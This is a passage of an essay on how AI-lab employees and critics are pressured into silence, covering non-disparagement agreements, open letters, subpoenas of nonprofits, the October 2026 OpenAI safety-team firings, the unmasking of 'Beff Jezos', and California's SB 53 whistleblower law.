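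The exit agreements bound only people who had left OpenAI. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was also a "chilling effect" on current staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying teams had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish.

Anthropic had used similar terms. In the summer of 2024 Oliver Habryka of LessWrong wrote that the company had asked departing employees to promise not to disparage it and to keep that promise secret. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, confirmed that some severance agreements had contained such promises. He said that Anthropic was removing them and that people who had signed were free to say so and to raise safety concerns. Attaching conditions to severance, which is extra money, is milder than threatening to take back pay people have already earned. Even so, for about two years some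 of the people who could best judge whether Anthropic was as careful as it said had promised not to criticize it.

### Two letters and the missing names

On 4 June 2024, eleven current or former OpenAI employees and two current or former Google DeepMind employees published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop agreements that ban criticism, set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board and regulators, tolerate open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public after other routes fail. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report crimes, but many of the risks that worried them weren't illegal.

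Six of the thirteen signers stayed anonymous, according to *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough*. All six were current or former OpenAI employees, including every signer who still worked there. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only signer who used his name while employed at a frontier lab. He had once worked at Anthropic and later said he had signed one of its non-disparagement agreements.

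The signers gave few examples of actual danger. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press was that Microsoft might have released a version of GPT-4 in its search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this, but about a week later confirmed that it had tested such a version without first getting approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. The breach was modest, but it shows why a company's first denial shouldn't settle a dispute with a former employee.

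The July 2026 letter on pacing had far more signers, and a smaller share of them were anonymous, 24 percent compared with 46 percent. On the first day, akrolsmir saved a count that showed 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

Lab employees didn't necessarily become braver in those two years. The 2024 signers accused their employers of silencing people, while the 2026 signers made a mild request of the government. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with the chief executive. Any pressure to sign must have been weak, because about nine in ten of Anthropic's employees hadn't signed by the first evening.

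The 267 people who still withheld their names are harder to explain. Some worked for companies that hadn't endorsed the letter. Others may have feared strangers online, a future employer or visa trouble more than their current boss, or just valued privacy. Nobody has published a survey of their reasons.

### OpenAI employees against their president

At a tense meeting in May 2026, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's global affairs chief, about its links to Leading the Future, a super PAC that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had helped to fund. One employee described the meeting to Transformer, which published the account in *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June the company published a statement distancing itself from the group. Lovely (2026) later used internal Slack messages to report on the dispute in *How employees forced OpenAI’s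 president to back down*.

By July, seven current OpenAI employees had gone further and given more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC formed partly to counter the network Brockman backed, according to *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026). That averages about $31,000 each. They couldn't give anonymously, because a federal super PAC must report the name and employer of anyone who gives more than $200.

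They were arguing about their president's politics, which involves no trade secrets. Skilled researchers are also expensive to replace. And a company can ignore one unhappy employee more easily than a group, as more than 700 OpenAI employees had shown in 2023 when they threatened to leave unless the board took Altman back.

### Subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

OpenAI subpoenaed Encode, the three-person nonprofit, and other critics. NBC News reported in October 2025 that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas. Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy delivered his at home while he was having dinner. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project and later counted the attacks on the safety camp, also received one. He said insurers then refused to cover his organization.

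OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing it, was behind these groups. It had some reason to ask, since Musk had given $10 million in 2015 to the Future of Life Institute, one of the seven groups. But the company could have asked about his money without demanding Encode's contacts with journalists and Congress. Johnston said Musk had never funded the Midas Project, and a shorter request would have established that.

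Some critics blame the political style of Lehane, a veteran Democratic operative. In *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, Lapowsky describes him as bringing to OpenAI the tactics that had earlier defeated politicians the cryptocurrency industry disliked. That gives people a reason to suspect intimidation, but it isn't evidence that Lehane chose the recipients.

Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, objected on X. He called his post "possibly a risk to my whole career" and said that what the company was doing didn't seem great. He was still at OpenAI nine months later, when he signed the pacing letter, but in a different role. Nothing public connects that change to his objection. His fear may have been exaggerated, or voicing it publicly may have made it awkward for OpenAI to punish him.

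Calvin and Johnston kept speaking out after the subpoenas, and both became better known. A smaller group with no lawyer might have concluded that criticizing OpenAI was too risky, and outsiders would have no way of knowing.

### The dismissals of October 2026

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni from its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. Balesni was also working on agreements between companies to preserve "monitorability", people's ability to check what a model is doing, for instance by reading its written reasoning. Wang managed programs on the safety team.

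OpenAI told Forlini (2026), the author of *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations of its rules on handling information. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, quotes the company as saying that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (CBS News, 2026) covers a statement in which the company said it had investigated thoroughly before firing them. OpenAI published no details of what each person had done.

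The three gave theirs in a letter to OpenAI's oversight committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Their answers differ by person:

- Korbak said the company told him, orally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI was writing the rules for the investigation as it went along.
- Balesni had shared material with outsiders while working on the agreements between companies. He said he took out sensitive details first and kept his managers informed, and that board members and senior executives knew about the work.
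- Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, she said, and the IT department had failed to remove it when she asked. She opened one sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied being the source for a September article in The Information about OpenAI's models becoming harder to monitor, and said the leak had damaged their own work. They feared the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR.

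These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while doing sincere safety work, particularly if the rules are changing. The dispute is over whether the rules were clear at the time, and whether OpenAI would have fired someone who broke them for another purpose. The company has the policies, emails and access logs that could resolve this. It may have decent legal reasons for not releasing them, but until it does, readers can only weigh one general accusation against three detailed denials.

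OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. By his account, discussed in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, the company told him he would have received only a warning if he hadn't written a memo about its poor security. OpenAI denied that concerns he raised with the board had led to his dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. The company said she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

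In each case the company blamed the employee's conduct, and the employee suspected punishment for dissent. A company would cite conduct whether it wanted to get rid of a critic or had caught someone misbehaving. Several such disputes at one company are suspicious, but judging how suspicious would require comparing how often OpenAI dismisses safety staff and other staff for mishandling information.

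The three researchers had two fears, and one hasn't come true so far. In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that METR and three other organizations would work inside the company as assessors. The other fear, that former colleagues would become afraid to talk to outsiders, could be correct even if OpenAI's account of the firings is fully accurate, because employees who don't know what they're allowed to share will share less than the rules permit.

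### Forbes and Beff Jezos

Verdon lost his anonymity against his will. *Forbes* identified him as "Beff Jezos" by comparing details from the account's posts with public facts about Verdon and having a forensics expert compare recordings of the two voices. Verdon confirmed it. The magazine said naming him was in the public interest because his influence was growing.

The case for publishing was fairly good. Well-known investors, including Marc Andreessen, were promoting Verdon's movement, and Verdon had founded Extropic, a startup making hardware for AI. Readers might want to know that a man telling the public that faster AI is a moral duty is also building a company that would profit from it.

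Many accelerationists called the article doxxing, the publication of someone's identity to expose them to harassment. Verdon hadn't broken any law or held any office, and readers could judge his arguments without his name. Later that month, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the pseudonym had given him freedom to explore ideas. *Forbes* could have reported that Jezos ran an AI hardware company without naming him. That would have disclosed his financial interest and preserved his privacy, though other people might then have identified him quickly.

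Some of Verdon's opponents took his side. The blogger thezvi, who thinks Verdon's ideas could help get everyone killed, condemned *Forbes* anyway. People close to the safety camp had their own reason to care. In 2020 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog was popular among rationalists, had deleted it because *The New York Times* planned to print his surname.

Being named did Verdon little measurable harm. He ran his own company, Extropic, so no employer could fire him, and the company announced $14.1 million in funding within days. An accelerationist employed by a university or a safety-minded lab might have suffered more, and might reasonably have read the article as a warning.

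### Dissent inside the safety camp

Sriram Krishnan suspected that safety organizations contain too little disagreement. First-hand accounts give him some support, though few come from accelerationists.

In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper that criticized the study of existential risk for relying too much on a few utopian ideas and too little on democratic debate. Cremer then wrote that some colleagues had responded to drafts by urging them not to publish, or by warning that they could lose funding. She said the two had lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. In January 2023 about ten effective altruists published a long critique, *Doing EA Better*, under a shared pseudonym. They said they feared for their careers, and argued that the movement welcomes criticism of its details much more readily than criticism of its foundations. Many forum users voted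 for the post, so the group may have overestimated how hostile their readers would be, though forum users don't decide who gets grants.

Yao Shunyu, a researcher who left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, wrote that about 40 percent of his reason for leaving was Anthropic's description of China as an "adversarial nation". He believed that most of his colleagues also disagreed with the description, but he saw no way to stay. If he was right about them, many people at Anthropic were keeping quiet about a policy that Amodei has made central to the company's public position.

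In April 2025, three researchers left Epoch AI, which safety donors fund heavily, to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Former allies attacked them online, and Habryka complained that Epoch's research seemed to be contributing directly to more capable AI. The founders lost standing with those people but gained wealthy investors. Accelerationists inside safety organizations may rarely say they have suffered for their views because they can leave for a job that probably pays better, while a lab employee who decides the work is too dangerous usually has to take a pay cut.

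People who speak up can also risk their reputation among accelerationists. In one post, Vie McCoy, an OpenAI employee who signed the pacing letter, acknowledged that it wouldn't please "my accelerationist followers" and promised them to fight against a permanent pause. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, includes the post.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to stop them from reporting it. A catastrophic risk is, broadly, a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The law also protects employees who report that a company has broken SB 53. The largest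 developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates.

The rules for lawsuits favor the employee, who only has to show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate reasons.

But "covered employee" means someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably wouldn't have qualified. The law also covers only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. It doesn't cover posts on X, interviews or conversations with an outside evaluator.

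Korbak, Wang and Balesni probably held the kind of job SB 53 covers. The law doesn't protect talking to METR, though, so a claim would have to rest on concerns they had raised with managers or officials. If one of them brought a claim and got past the first step, OpenAI would have to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced a broader bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. It would cover workers at AI companies generally, including contractors, and protect reports to regulators, to Congress or inside the company. Workers could not sign these rights away, even in agreements like OpenAI's. The bill appears not to have reached a vote in either chamber. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

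### Fear of lost standing, and fear of lost money

The spiral of silence concerns people who keep quiet because they think few others agree with them. Hilton kept quiet because speaking up would have put his shares at risk, even if every American had agreed with him. Contracts and salaries can silence people just as easily when most others share their opinion.

The two problems need different remedies. An anonymous survey could help a researcher who wrongly believes that colleagues would laugh, but it would not help someone bound by an exit agreement, who needs the company or a law to release them. Cremer and Kemp faced both problems, since the people whose respect they risked losing were close to the people who awarded the grants.

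High standing eases the financial pressure but doesn't remove it. Jan Leike criticized OpenAI when he resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. A little-known engineer can't count on a job offer from a rival, and criticizing an employer publicly may make it harder to get hired elsewhere.

OpenAI's release of its former staff in May 2024 allows a rough test of how much the contracts mattered. A researcher could count how many of them criticized the company in the year before and the year after, then do the same for former Google staff, who faced no such threat. A jump at OpenAI alone would suggest that the contracts had been the main obstacle. If hardly anyone new spoke up, standing, loyalty or contentment would better explain the silence. Several safety researchers left OpenAI that spring with fresh reasons to complain, which could also raise the later count.

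### People who leave no record

Famous cases are a poor guide to how risky it is to speak up. Suppose 100 employees raise concerns with their managers, and the company punishes 10 of them. Nine of those 10 go to the press because they have little left to lose, while only one of the other 90 does. The public hears about 10 people, nine of whom were punished, and concludes that the company punishes almost everyone who complains, when it punishes one in ten.

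Counting only the people who spoke up can also cause the opposite error, making the company look more tolerant than it is. The 100 who spoke up presumably thought they wouldn't be punished. Colleagues who correctly expected to lose their jobs if they spoke said nothing, so there is no record of them.

The cases also come from few organizations. OpenAI appears in most of them, perhaps because it treats critics worse, but also because more reporters cover it and its employees post a lot. thezvi noticed that staff of SpaceX's AI division were conspicuously missing from the pacing letter. They may have disagreed with it, feared their employer or never received the link. Accelerationists who keep quiet at safety organizations are probably the least visible, since those who tire of keeping quiet can resign, take a better-paid job and never explain why.

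Some better evidence is due from 2027, when California's attorney general must start publishing a yearly, anonymized summary of whistleblower reports made under SB 53. The summary will include people whose complaints never became news, but it will still leave out those who decided not to complain.
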